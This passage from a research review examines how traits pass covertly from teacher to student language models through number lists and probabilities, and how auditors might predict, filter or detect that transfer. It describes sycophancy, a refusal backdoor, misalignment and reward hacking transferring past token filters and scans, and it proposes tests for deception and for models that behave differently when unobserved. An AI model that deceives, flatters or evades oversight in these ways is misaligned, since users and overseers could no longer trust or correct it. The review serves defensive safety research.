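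- Entanglement-weighted drift multiplies each carrier's change in probability by the strength of its link to the answer and adds up the results.
- Entangled-carrier vector similarity compares a vector for the answer with a vector for the carrier most strongly linked to the teacher's trait.

The next table shows how well each measure correlated with the matrix in Qwen2.5-7B. The last three columns are averages over colours, cities, animals and trees. From left to right, they show results for students trained on numbers that the teacher wrote, on the teacher's probabilities for numbers, and on its probabilities for 100 randomly chosen tokens.

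| Measure | Range over 12 settings | Written numbers | Number probabilities | Random-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-vector steering | 0.35 to 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Vector similarity | 0.28 to 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Carrier-drift similarity | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Entangled-carrier information | −0.13 to 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Entanglement-weighted drift | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
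| Entangled-carrier vector similarity | −0.04 to 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Steering did much better than any entanglement-based measure. It has a built-in advantage because it measures the same answers to the same questions as the matrix, with steering in place of training. Carrier-drift similarity also did well without that advantage, using only the carriers' probabilities. Token probabilities therefore contain useful information about transfer, but it is spread over the whole set of numbers, so picking out the few numbers most strongly linked to an answer loses most of it.

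Tokenization may partly explain why the entanglement measures are weak. Qwen2.5 splits a two-digit number into two tokens, while each random carrier is a single token. All three measures improved with the random tokens, as expected if entanglement links individual tokens. However, numbers also have meanings that random tokens may lack, so the number of tokens may not be the only difference.

The table can't show whether steering predicts better than a name's token count or frequency. Before computing the correlations, Zhao and Zhong subtracted the averages for each teacher and each answer, as in the earlier formula for a specific link between an animal and a number. Token count and frequency depend only on the name, so if rare names gained 2 nats more than common ones whatever the teacher loved, subtracting each answer's average would remove the entire effect. The adjusted matrix shows which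 concepts affect each other, not which are easy to implant in general. Only 30 of its 900 entries concern a teacher's own favourite.

A similar method keeps the parts that this adjustment removes. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, a 2026 post, proposes training one student per trait, testing every student on every trait and fitting

score(i, j) = μ + r_i + c_j + γ × (1 if i = j, otherwise 0) + noise

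where i is the trait that a student's teacher had and j is the trait in the test. The term r_i is high if student i scores high on everything, and c_j is high if every student scores high on trait j. What remains is γ, the extra gain when the two traits match. For business, politics and entertainment as topics in Pythia-410M, γ was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24.

To compare the predictors fairly, one could give each trait its own γ and test whether token count, frequency, steerability or teacher preference predicts it best. One could also use these traits to test whether frequency predicts c_j, a name's tendency to rise whatever the teacher loves. Both tests would require many more than three traits, chosen before anyone knows which ones transfer. The post warns that researchers may otherwise focus on the traits that worked, and concludes that there is still no reliable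 way to predict which traits will transfer.

### Divergence tokens

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transfer requires token entanglement. Students still acquired the teacher's preference after the researchers excluded entangled tokens from the training signal. Entangled tokens are therefore not the only carrier, though they could still contribute when present.

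They found the signal in divergence tokens instead, which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens after the same text. Suppose three teachers continue "412, 87". If all three would write "3" next, that token gives no clue to the teacher's favourite animal. If the cat teacher would write "3" and the other two "5", a "3" is evidence that the teacher prefers cats. Such positions are rare, but according to Nief and colleagues, transfer disappeared when Schrodi's team excluded these positions from the training loss.

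A divergence token doesn't need any special link to the animal's name. The digit "3" can favour cats in one context and owls in another, which may be why fixed lists of linked numbers predict so little. This may also be why more varied data helps, since only the teacher's actual preference fits all the divergence tokens at once.

Divergence tokens could in principle predict how well a concept transfers, because finding them requires only teachers. One could count how often each teacher differs from the others and check whether concepts with more divergence tokens transfer better. Schrodi and colleagues' result shows where the signal is, but a count might still predict poorly, since Blank and colleagues found that students can learn a vector well from numbers without any visible change in behaviour.

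### Number frequencies

If a number's meaning depends on its context, number frequencies alone should carry little of a preference. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's 10,000 replies. They then had the untuned model write replies and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new sequences had the teacher's number frequencies, but each number was independent of the prompt and of the numbers before it.

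| Models | Preferences | Share of transfer that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Three Pythia-160M models | four | 40–92% |
| Four OLMo-1B models | elephant | 5–36% |

In Pythia, then, knowing which numbers a teacher overuses may help a lot in predicting transfer. In OLMo, most of the signal is in the order or context of the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found, in shuffling experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, that transfer fell sharply when numbers lost their context. Schrodi's team found the same in similar experiments on Qwen and Gemma.

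Pythia and OLMo have similar tokenizers, so tokenization is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between them. The share of transfer that number frequencies alone preserved also changed during the pretraining of a single model. For a preference for dogs in Pythia-160M, frequencies preserved about 62% of the transfer at the final checkpoint but nearly all of it at two earlier ones. This share depended mainly on which checkpoint was the teacher and hardly at all on the student. An assessor who wants to use number frequencies as a predictor should therefore repeat this test on the specific teacher being assessed.

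### Why a failed transfer doesn't make a concept safe

All of these predictors are judged by whether a concept transferred, which often depends on the training setup. Eagle, for example, transferred strongly at rank 64 but only weakly at rank 8. A researcher who stopped at rank 8 might have looked for a property of the word "eagle" to explain the weak transfer.

The effect of the system prompt also varies with rank. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher answered with "wolf" when Nief and colleagues used the same prompt in training and testing, compared with 8.9% before training:

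| System prompt | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces the model as Qwen | 1% | 21% | 50% | 37% |
| Introduces it as Claude | 46% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
| Introduces it as ChatGPT | 61% | 98% | 96% | 36% |
| "You are helpful." | 12% | 13% | 13% | 11% |

Training at rank 2 with Qwen's default prompt appears to make the model avoid wolves, whereas training at the same rank with the ChatGPT prompt produces a strong preference for them. When the model was trained with the ChatGPT prompt and tested with the Qwen one, "wolf" stayed at or below 1% at every rank shown.

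The tokens that clearly matter here are in the prompt, not in the animal's name. For cat and eagle, Nief and colleagues switched on the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the model's default system prompt, and this restored most of the preference. Switching it on everywhere else had little effect. A test with the wrong system prompt can therefore miss a preference a student has learned.

The amount of data matters too. In the earlier experiments, a preference for dogs was the one that most persistently failed to transfer, through both numbers and paraphrased text. But when Feng used 250,000 examples and tuned the learning rate, it transferred at every adapter rank tested. Repeating a small dataset was less effective than using more distinct examples. At high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 examples of cat data produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800.

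A concept that resists one optimizer or channel may be easy to implant with another. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer than the usual Adam. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with it in Pythia by using a much higher learning rate, even when they trained all the weights. Results across base models are also mixed. Numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats raised "cat" from 2% to 68% in a student of the same size, but changed it by less than four percentage points in four other sizes of Qwen2.5. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments, however, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

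Even within one model, whether a preference transfers can depend on the carrier. The post on confusion matrices reports that in the original experiments, a preference for sequoias passed to GPT-4.1 nano through numbers but not through code.

A teacher's other preferences can also block a transfer. In selected examples from Zhao and Zhong, "lion" gained 5.4 nats when the teacher preferred only lions. It gained 1.5 when the teacher also preferred wolves, and lost 0.7 when the teacher preferred lions and sharks. Each result comes from a single training run, but a larger test with 100 random pairs of colours is consistent with this. Zhao and Zhong grouped the pairs by whether the two colours shifted the teacher's activations in similar or opposing directions. One colour rose above the control while the other fell below it in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposing ones.

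Finally, a preference can be present before it shows up in a student's answers, because many tests sample answers with settings that discard unlikely tokens. In one of Feng's runs, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand training steps, and then the rate seemed to jump, even though the probability of "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start. Measuring that probability directly would have revealed the preference much earlier.

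## Judging safety-relevant concepts

Most experiments so far have implanted a preference for something with a name, such as an animal, a colour or a brand. Safety auditors worry more about deception, refusal, resistance to human oversight and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The token evidence applies to the names of these concepts and, to some extent, to what a model says about them, but it is of little use for predicting whether a model will deceive or flatter anyone.

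### Word, preference and behaviour

The word "deception", a model's stated preference about deception, and its deceptive behaviour can each change without the others changing. The word is a string of one or more tokens, and an assessor can record its spellings, frequency and training level as for any other word. The stated preference is the model's answer when someone asks about deception. The behaviour is what the model does, such as misleading a user about its work.

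| Concept | Stated preference | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | says that it values honesty | misleads a user |
| Sycophancy | says that it likes to agree | drops a correct answer when the user objects |
| Refusal | says that it would decline a harmful request | declines one |
| Oversight | says that it welcomes human supervision | lets people inspect and correct it |

The frequency of a concept's name in training text is often a poor guide to how frequently the text shows the behaviour. A model that refuses a request usually writes something like "I can't help with that" without using the word "refusal". "Sycophancy" is an uncommon word, but people agree with each other in text very often. "Oversight" can mean supervision or a careless mistake, so a count of the word mixes the two.

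*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often a shift in a word's probability changes a model's answers. A student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight attempts per prompt, without ever seeing a teacher's text. A judge model scored each attempt by the probability it assigned to the list, and training then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The judge was a version of the student's base model that preferred one animal, such as elephants. A second student trained under a judge that preferred another, such as tigers.

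They tracked a margin B, the average log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger" over 40 test items, and defined transfer as

S = ½ × (change in B under the elephant judge − change in B under the tiger judge)

If B rises by 0.05 under the elephant judge and falls by 0.02 under the tiger judge, S is 0.035. The ratio of the two names' probabilities is then about 7% higher in one student than in the other. This is typical of the small effects they found.

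The margin moved in the judge's direction in 18 of 46 combinations of model, animals, type of judge and type of list. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve combinations. The choice of animal shifted towards the judge's favourite in only two of these, by less than one percentage point, and neither shift was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

A name's spelling was part of the reason. In one Llama model, transfer was twice as strong for sloth and lemur as for warbler and slug, yet the student's choices changed only for warbler and slug. Direct answers began with a capitalised singular, such as "Warbler", and the shift had reached that form only for warbler and slug. An assessor who scores the wrong spelling could therefore report a preference that users would never see, or miss one that they would see.

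The word can also have an effect without the preference. Judges told "You hate X" largely kept the bias toward larger or smaller numbers that they had shown when told "You love X". Kim and Choi conclude that this bias comes mostly from the animal's name being in the prompt. In training, transfer occurred in five of six combinations when the judge was told that it loved the animal, three when told that it hated the animal, and two when told only that it had read about the animal. Tests of "deception" should compare a teacher told to value it with one told to reject it, because both prompts contain the word.

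### Judges that like rude, harsh or persuasive answers

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with dispositions. They told one judge in its prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers, and the rules excluded both adjectives. Kim and Choi tested twelve combinations, with 40 pairs of students in each.

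By the end of training, the students' descriptions of their own manner had shifted in six combinations, four towards the judge's disposition and two away from it. One of the shifts away occurred in a Qwen model under a judge that liked rudeness. The model became less likely than its partner to describe itself as rude, but its scores on forced-choice questions about the same disposition moved towards rudeness.

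Kim and Choi describe the changes in the forced-choice and open questions as behaviour, but in this report's terms they are stated preferences, because Kim and Choi scored the likelihood of sentences that the student might use to describe itself. They did not test whether the students were ruder to users. The choices implied by those scores also changed by at most one percentage point.

Token count can't explain these results, because the design cancels differences in length between the two names. A measurement made before training helps explain them. It compared which lists the judge prefers with which lists become more likely when the student's own preference increases. The three combinations where these agreed least showed no transfer, and the other nine all began to move in the direction the measurement predicted.

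### Sycophancy with the agreement words removed

Madl's *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* contains a more direct test of behaviour. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's claim whether or not it is true, but a model that has simply become fonder of the word "yes" does the same. Madl separated the two by measuring

transfer = change in agreement with false claims − change in agreement with true claims

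where both changes are relative to the original model. If training raises agreement with all claims by 3 nats, the result is 0. If it raises agreement only with false claims, the result is 3.

The teacher was Gemma-3-1B, fine-tuned to agree with factual claims and to answer neutrally otherwise. Its agreement score on false claims about facts it had learned rose from −5.2 to +15.2 nats. On factual questions without a claim, its probability of using words of agreement was only 0.002, so it had learned to agree specifically in response to claims.

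A student then trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities for new prompts that contained claims. The loss excluded tokens that mark agreement or correction, such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong". The student still acquired an average of 0.63 of the teacher's effect over three runs (range 0.60 to 0.67). It also repeated the user's specific false answer more often, which a bias toward "yes" wouldn't explain.

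Madl next removed the neighbours of the agreement and correction tokens, the step that had nearly stopped single words from leaking:

| Trait | Own tokens removed | Neighbours removed as well |
|---|---|---|
| Single word (Pythia-410M) | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Sycophancy (Gemma-3-1B) | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The rows use different units (a probability in the first, a share of the teacher's effect in the second), but the contrast between them is large. Removing up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted the model's stance, along with their neighbours, didn't eliminate the sycophancy either.

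To find out where the student had stored the behaviour, Madl trained different parts of it separately. Training only the internal weights (everything except the output rows) produced 0.66 of the teacher's effect. Training only the output rows produced 0.08, or 0.21 after extra training brought the loss down to the same level. Madl also swapped parts between the trained student and the original model. The student's internal layers kept the whole effect when combined with the original output rows, while the original layers showed almost none when combined with the student's output rows.

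Swapping parts this way doesn't by itself distinguish sycophancy from a preference for a word, because both survived in the student's internal layers. Removing the neighbours does distinguish them, because it affects the two differently.

The results were similar in Qwen2.5-3B and for a teacher that contradicted users whatever they said, with students acquiring 0.49 to 0.69 of the teacher's effect. For sycophancy, a separate model that evaluated the students' free-form replies also detected the behaviour when only the internal weights had been trained, and essentially none when only the output rows had been. This evaluation was uninformative for the contradicting teacher because the model couldn't distinguish disagreement from merely declining to agree.

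The experiment used only about 20 held-out facts, and its training prompts contained claims for the student to respond to. It shows that deleting the obvious words doesn't stop the student from learning sycophancy from such data, but sycophancy might not pass as well through lists of numbers.

A harmless imitation of a backdoor gave a similar result for refusal. The teacher refused requests marked as restricted unless a trigger was present. Students learned nearly the whole rule even with the words for accepting and refusing excluded from the loss, scoring 1.90 to 1.99 against the teacher's 2.0. Madl again located the learned rule in the internal weights.

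### Why a token check can't clear a behaviour

A token check tests whether a vocabulary entry is rare, badly trained, linked to other entries or unusually probable. But whether a reply is sycophantic depends on the situation. "Yes" is correct in response to a true claim and sycophantic in response to a false one, so the probability of "yes" alone can't distinguish the two. Sycophancy can also take many forms, including an apology, a changed answer or a compliment. And if the check uses neutral prompts, it leaves out the situations in which the model would be sycophantic.

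A clean token check therefore can't distinguish a sycophantic model from an honest one. A positive result is also hard to use. In Madl's test, a scan for tokens with unusually raised probabilities flagged the sycophantic student, but editing those tokens' output rows did not change the behaviour.

### What instruction tuning did to common words

Madl also applied the token methods to OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model whose changes came from its developers' normal training. Comparing it with its base model on neutral prompts shows which words instruction tuning made more likely. The probability of "always" rose the most, relative to words of similar frequency. "Often", "usually", "typically", "generally" and "avoid" were also among the words that rose most.

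To see whether related tokens supported these rises, Madl made each word's output row perpendicular to its neighbours' rows and calculated

surviving fraction = (edited probability − base probability) / (tuned probability − base probability)

The fraction fell to about 0. A random edit of the same size left the rises intact or increased them, with a fraction of about 1.9. The same geometry that let a masked brand name leak can therefore help express changes from ordinary tuning.

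The 7-billion-parameter version supports the list of words, because the same kinds of words rose most, but it doesn't support the explanation for the list, because the surviving fraction was unstable. The fraction's denominator is the rise in a word's probability from tuning, which was close to zero. If tuning raises a word's probability from 1.00% to 1.01%, an error of 0.02 percentage points in the edited probability changes the fraction by 2.

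Such a list does not reliably show the tuned model's character. Madl classes "avoid" as soft refusal, but the word is also common in ordinary advice, such as avoiding added sugar. "Always" suggests overconfidence, while "often" and "usually" suggest caution. An assessor would have to test how the tuned model answers requests and questions to know whether it refuses too much or is overconfident.

The changes weren't hidden either, since instruction tuning is expected to produce a careful and helpful tone. In a small follow-up, Madl trained a new student on the tuned model's probabilities, with the raised word removed from both the loss and the text. The word's probability still rose to 1.7 times its base value, 6–28% of the rise in the tuned model. So a filter for single words would have weakened this change in tone but not prevented it.

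### Sycophancy and misalignment in other studies

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy spread in a real training pipeline. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models answered correctly, objected to each answer in eleven ways, and counted how often a model switched to a wrong one. For OLMo-3-7B, the switching rate rose from 12% to 32% during direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage that trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

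The pairs contained no clear examples of the behaviour. Only 4% had more than one turn, and in the eleven where a user corrected a fact, the model wasn't giving in to a false objection. The preferred responses were no more likely to agree with users than the rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%).

In the half of the data that had most of the effect, a large Qwen3 model wrote all the preferred responses and a small one wrote all the rejected responses. The large model's sycophancy rate was 22.5 times the small model's. A student trained on these pairs had a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% for a student trained with the labels swapped. Across 15 students trained on responses from different pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates.

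This predictor measures the teachers' behavior and needs no information about tokens. But larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect the gap in ability between the two teachers. Comparing teachers of equal ability that differ in sycophancy would separate the two explanations.

Behaviours can also pass between models with different tokenizers. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used prompts telling a model to be sycophantic or evil. For each prompt, they used logit-linear selection, with OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as the teacher, to pick 25,000 response pairs from about 740,000. Training on the selected pairs increased the prompted trait in all five student models, including Llama and Qwen models. A quirk in how one tokenizer encodes a word is unlikely to explain this.

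They detected the traits by searching for a readable system prompt that would account for the data. For almost all the students, at least one of three searches found a prompt from which a language-model auditor could often infer the trait. One prompt recovered from the misalignment data began with an instruction to imagine being "a malevolent AI". The search doesn't require a suspicious word as a starting point because it looks for a meaning that fits the whole dataset.

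The evidence that number lists can transmit sycophancy is weaker. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained GPT-2 students on lists from a sycophantic teacher and report that sycophancy jumped to about 94% after 250 examples. Truthfulness, helpfulness and other qualities also got worse. However, they scored answers with a small model that measures sentence similarity, which may not distinguish "the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is not flat." The jump needs confirming with a test like Madl's or Blank's.

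More complex behaviours can pass to students too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agentic task both transferred, though the results were sensitive to the exact setup. Like the misalignment in Cloud and colleagues' students, these traits have no single name whose tokens an assessor could measure. None of the studies' main findings concerns token count, frequency or training level, so they can't show whether those properties predict which safety-relevant traits transfer.

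### One assessment from start to finish

The table shows the steps of an assessment for two concepts, preference for a brand with a one-token name in Pythia-410M and sycophancy in Gemma-3-1B. All published figures come from Madl.

| Step | Brand preference | Sycophancy | What the results permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Published: one token for each of ten brands | Unmeasured | The brand suits a single-token test. Splits of "sycophancy" would describe only the word. |
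| Frequency | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | No conclusion. A count would help with the brand but not with the behaviour. |
| Training level | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | No conclusion. A badly trained brand token would be a reason to test another spelling. |
| Linked tokens | Published: correlation of 0.29 between similarity to the brand's output row and rise in logit | Published: removing neighbours lowers transfer only from 0.63 to 0.59 | Related words can carry the brand preference. They explain little of the sycophancy. |
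| Masked test | Published: average probability of 0.40, range 0.09 to 0.75 | Published: 0.63 of the teacher's effect | Removing the obvious tokens from the loss is not enough in either case. |
| Steerability | Unmeasured | Unmeasured for this teacher | No conclusion about how easily a steering vector would produce either trait. |

The correlation of 0.29 is weak evidence on its own. But raising only the brand's neighbours, without a biased teacher, made the brand 412 times as likely as raising random tokens of similar frequency did. The two figures in the masked test don't show that sycophancy is easier to implant than a brand preference, because one is a probability and the other is a share of the teacher's effect.

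An assessor could quickly fill most of the gaps in the brand's assessment, because Pythia's training text and weights are public. Filling the same gaps for the word "sycophancy" would hardly improve its assessment. Measuring how often the teacher gives in to false objections, and then trying steering, would be more useful.

Steering sycophancy would probably need more than one vector. According to Blank and colleagues, earlier studies found that a direction in a model's activations affects sycophancy, and that agreeing with users and flattering them have independent directions. A vector built from examples of flattery might therefore be of little use for judging whether the model abandons correct answers.

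None of these studies tested deception or resistance to oversight directly, but Madl's subtraction is a possible starting point. For deception, one could compare how often a model makes false statements about facts it demonstrably knows when they would help it reach a goal and when they would not. For resistance to oversight, one could compare how often it departs from its instructions when told that people will check its work and when told that nobody will. Subtracting one rate from the other removes errors that the model makes in both situations, and neither measure depends on how the tokenizer splits the concept's name.

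## Choosing safeguards in tokenizer design, training and auditing

A developer can act on these findings when building the tokenizer, generating training data, editing a model or auditing it. A better tokenizer has fewer glitch tokens, but there is little reason to expect it to stop covert transfer. Some changes to the training data reduce transfer, and auditing tools can often recover a hidden preference from the data or the finished model.

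### Building a cleaner vocabulary

The best-supported remedy for under-trained tokens is to train the tokenizer on the same text as the model, as the developers of GPT-NeoX did. Land and Bartolo also recommend preparing text the same way for the tokenizer, the model and the finished product. In GPT-2, for example, the tab and carriage-return characters appear to be untrained, which suggests that the training text lacked them even though they occur in normal use.

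Developers can also check the finished vocabulary for unreachable entries and train a small test model to see which tokens stay under-trained. These checks are especially useful after someone modifies an existing tokenizer. For StableLM2, Stability AI took OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer and added a rule that splits numbers into digits. The old multi-digit tokens stayed in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer could no longer produce them, so the model never learned them.

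Byte-pair encoding also leaves behind fragments such as "includ", which the tokenizer rarely uses once it has "include" and "including". Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, remove these fragments from an existing tokenizer without retraining the model. For each token they compute

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is how often the token itself appears in a large sample of tokenized text, and F₂ is how often longer tokens built from it appear. If "includ" appears 20 times by itself and 980 times inside longer tokens, R is 0.02. Useful pieces such as the prefix "re" can also have a low R, so Sun and colleagues remove a token only if it also nearly always has the same few neighbours in the text.

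By this measure, leftover fragments make up 4% of the English tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary, 5% in Qwen's, 8% in Llama 3's and 10% in Gemma 3's. Removing them barely affected performance. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on all six benchmarks, but by less than one point each. Sentences that had contained a fragment needed 1.6–4.5% more tokens. The models were also less affected by misspellings, which lowered Qwen3-8B's question-answering score by 0.8 points instead of 1.8.

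Sun and colleagues infer from the fragments' rarity that they are under-trained. Their method would probably miss complete strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", because R is low only for tokens that mostly occur inside longer ones. They did not test covert transfer, and nobody seems to have published a test of how trimming a vocabulary affects it. The effect is probably small, since the removed tokens are mostly word fragments, not names of concepts. Trimming might still be worthwhile for security, because rare tokens are convenient backdoor triggers.

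The case for changing the vocabulary's size or splitting digits is weaker. A smaller vocabulary would split more names into several tokens, but names like "Ronald Reagan" have passed to student models through ordinary text despite being split. Madl also found that the ratio of a model's width to its vocabulary size did not predict how much a masked token leaked. Qwen2.5 splits digits, which removes tokens such as "087", yet it still learns to prefer cats from number lists. No one seems to have tested covert transfer directly by training otherwise identical models with different vocabularies.

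### Changing how the teacher writes

Deleting a concept's name from the training data isn't enough, because a preference can pass through number lists that never contain the name, and through related words in other kinds of data. In its post on the original experiments, Anthropic warned that filtering may be unable to remove the signals at all. A developer who generates data with a teacher model can instead change how the teacher writes the data.

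One option is to stop the teacher from generating improbable tokens. Zur and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for owls, because they expected entangled numbers such as "087" to have low probabilities. When they allowed only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate of the transfer fell from 60% to about 28%. Fewer than 20 tokens can exceed 5% at any position, so this severe restriction makes the number lists much less varied. Likely tokens must also carry part of the preference. In other experiments, preferences passed to students even when the teacher always generated its most likely token.

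Changing the prompts or the mix of teachers seems to work better. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that paraphrasing the prompts mostly suppressed transfer, even though the same biased teacher wrote the answers. Combining data from Qwen and Gemma teachers usually suppressed it as well, although both teachers had the same preference. This is probably because the signal sits in the divergence tokens, about 5–18% of the total, which depend on the exact context and the model.

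These results apply to number lists. Mixing teachers is less likely to help with ordinary text, because phantom transfer works between model families and persisted even when a teacher's *answers* were paraphrased.

Banning the symbols that reveal a trait often moves it to other symbols, which Kim and Choi call the balloon effect. They found the character that a prompted teacher overused most at a given position, banned it, and generated new data. Another character then became overused in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and output format. This never happened in comparisons between neutral prompts. In one example, a snail-loving teacher wrote "Snail" when it could not use digits. When they banned the name, it switched to fragments such as "snai", and when they banned the name's first three letters, it switched to "snill".

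Bans can still reduce what a student learns. Kim and Choi compared students of teachers that loved ravens and snails, and measured how much the students' preferences between the two animals differed:

| Change to the number lists | Transfer that remained |
|---|---|
| Ban on 4 character features | 64% |
| Ban on 14 character features | 26% |
| Equal average first digit for both teachers | 104% |

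How clean a dataset looks is a poor guide to its safety. Equalising the first digits removed the most obvious difference between the two datasets but did not reduce transfer. Banning the 14 features removed about three quarters of the transfer, even though 81% of the original difference in the teachers' character frequencies remained.

How well a token ban works also depends on how the teacher acquired its preference. Kim and Choi's fine-tuned teachers mainly promoted the first token of the animal's name, and banning that token left no measurable route for the preference to pass through the output. A token ban is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a teacher known to have this kind of preference, but a poor one against a prompted teacher.

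### Patching the teacher

Kim and Choi also tried to block the preference inside the teacher. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and Kim and Choi identified a small group of them that pass the preference from the prompt to the output. While the teacher wrote ordinary number lists, they used activation patching to replace the outputs of these heads with those of a neutral teacher reading the same text.

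Patching 16 of these heads reduced transfer by 46% (95% confidence interval 20–72%) compared with patching 20 random heads. Patching a second group of heads along with them reduced it by 52% (18–87%). The 16 heads were selected using prompts about size, not about ravens or snails, so they may carry other traits too.

The experiment covered one pair of animals, one data format and one 4-billion-parameter model. The original effect was also small. In three baseline runs, the raven student's log-probability margin for "raven" over "snail" was 0.016 to 0.036 higher than the snail student's, a difference of at most about 4% in relative probability.

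Patching also requires a neutral version of the teacher. A developer who has one could usually generate the data with it instead, so patching is currently more useful for finding where a trait is transmitted than as a routine safeguard.

### Finding and repairing a raised token

Madl released distill-lint, a tool for auditing trained student models, alongside *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. It needs the student and its base model but not the teacher. The tool looks for tokens whose probability on neutral prompts has risen by an unusual amount, then tests whether making a suspect token's output row perpendicular to its neighbours' rows removes the rise. If it does, the tool can apply this edit and check the model again.

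The scan covers about 50,000 tokens, so if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean student (one trained without a trait) would produce about 2,500. To avoid this, Madl trained 30 clean students, recorded the largest anomaly in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima. The measured false-alarm rate on clean students was 6.7%, slightly above the intended 5%, although 30 students are too few to estimate it precisely.

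In one test, the scan almost perfectly separated 60 student models with a planted token preference from clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.999, which means a randomly chosen student with the preference had a 99.9% chance of getting a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. The scan worked even when the planted token had a probability of only about 0.02%. It ranked the right token among its top five candidates in 80% of cases.

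Madl warns that a clean scan doesn't rule out hidden behaviours, and that the result for a single model is a reason to investigate further but isn't conclusive. Because the scan uses neutral prompts, it might also miss a preference that appears only when someone asks about animals. In models that use the same table for embeddings and output rows, the repair also changes how the model processes the token as input.

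The repair requires knowing which token to edit. Madl tried to protect every token at once by making the output rows less concentrated in particular directions, but this ruined the model before it removed the preference. A developer who already suspects a particular token can also prevent nearly all of the leak by editing that token's row before distillation.

Storing all weights in a 16-bit format during training suppressed most of the token leak but hardly affected sycophancy, so it isn't a general defence.

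### Predicting transfer before training

It would be better to detect a problem before training the student. Madl tested a measure called coverage:

coverage = cos(d₀, u_T)

where d₀ is the first change that the teacher's data would make to the student's weights, and u_T is the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the trait. A high value means that the student would start moving in the teacher's direction.

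Coverage predicted transfer very well in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Its rank correlation with transfer was 0.95 across 54 kinds of random input. For one kind of noise that Madl had expected to transfer poorly, coverage predicted 81.5% accuracy, and the student reached 82.5%.

In language models, coverage separated single-token preferences that transferred from those that did not in Pythia-1B (AUROC 0.94), but it was no better than guessing in Qwen (0.49). At a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of harmless cases in Qwen, coverage missed 70% of the harmful ones. A low coverage score is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is safe.

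### Reading the trait from activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, audit a fine-tuned model by comparing it with its base model on ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they average the difference between the two models' activations over 10,000 samples. They then both translate these averages into words and use them as steering vectors.

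One test model was a Qwen2.5-7B student that had acquired a preference for cats from number lists. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the student wrote about coffee for cat lovers. An AI agent with access to this information correctly identified that the student's training centred on cats.

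Across 33 fine-tuned models, agents with these clues were more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. However, only one of the 33 models had learned through number lists, and cats transfer unusually well to Qwen. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though the model sometimes learned the intended lesson less well. A model without a readable trace could therefore still have a hidden trait.

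### Recovering the trait as text

An auditor can also search the training data before anyone trains a student on it. Hu and colleagues start from the fact that a prompted teacher's data should be easiest to predict with the teacher's own prompt. If the teacher used the system prompt s*, the average loss of the untuned model under another prompt s is

loss(s) = constant + average over x of KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

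where x is a request and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term is zero when s = s*. With enough unfiltered data, finding the prompt with the lowest loss would therefore reveal the teacher's instruction.

Searching all possible prompts is impractical, so SALVE first trains 128 vectors that take the place of a system prompt. It then prompts the model to describe those vectors, building the description sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that best predict the data. On number lists from Qwen teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the animal. Seven other search methods, which did not prompt the model to describe trained vectors, each failed to name it in all 20 attempts.

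The recovered prompts also had effects similar to those of the originals. Compared with Qwen's default prompt, they reduced loss by about three quarters as much as the teacher's real prompt did. When Hu and colleagues used them as system prompts, the model named the target animal 88% of the time.

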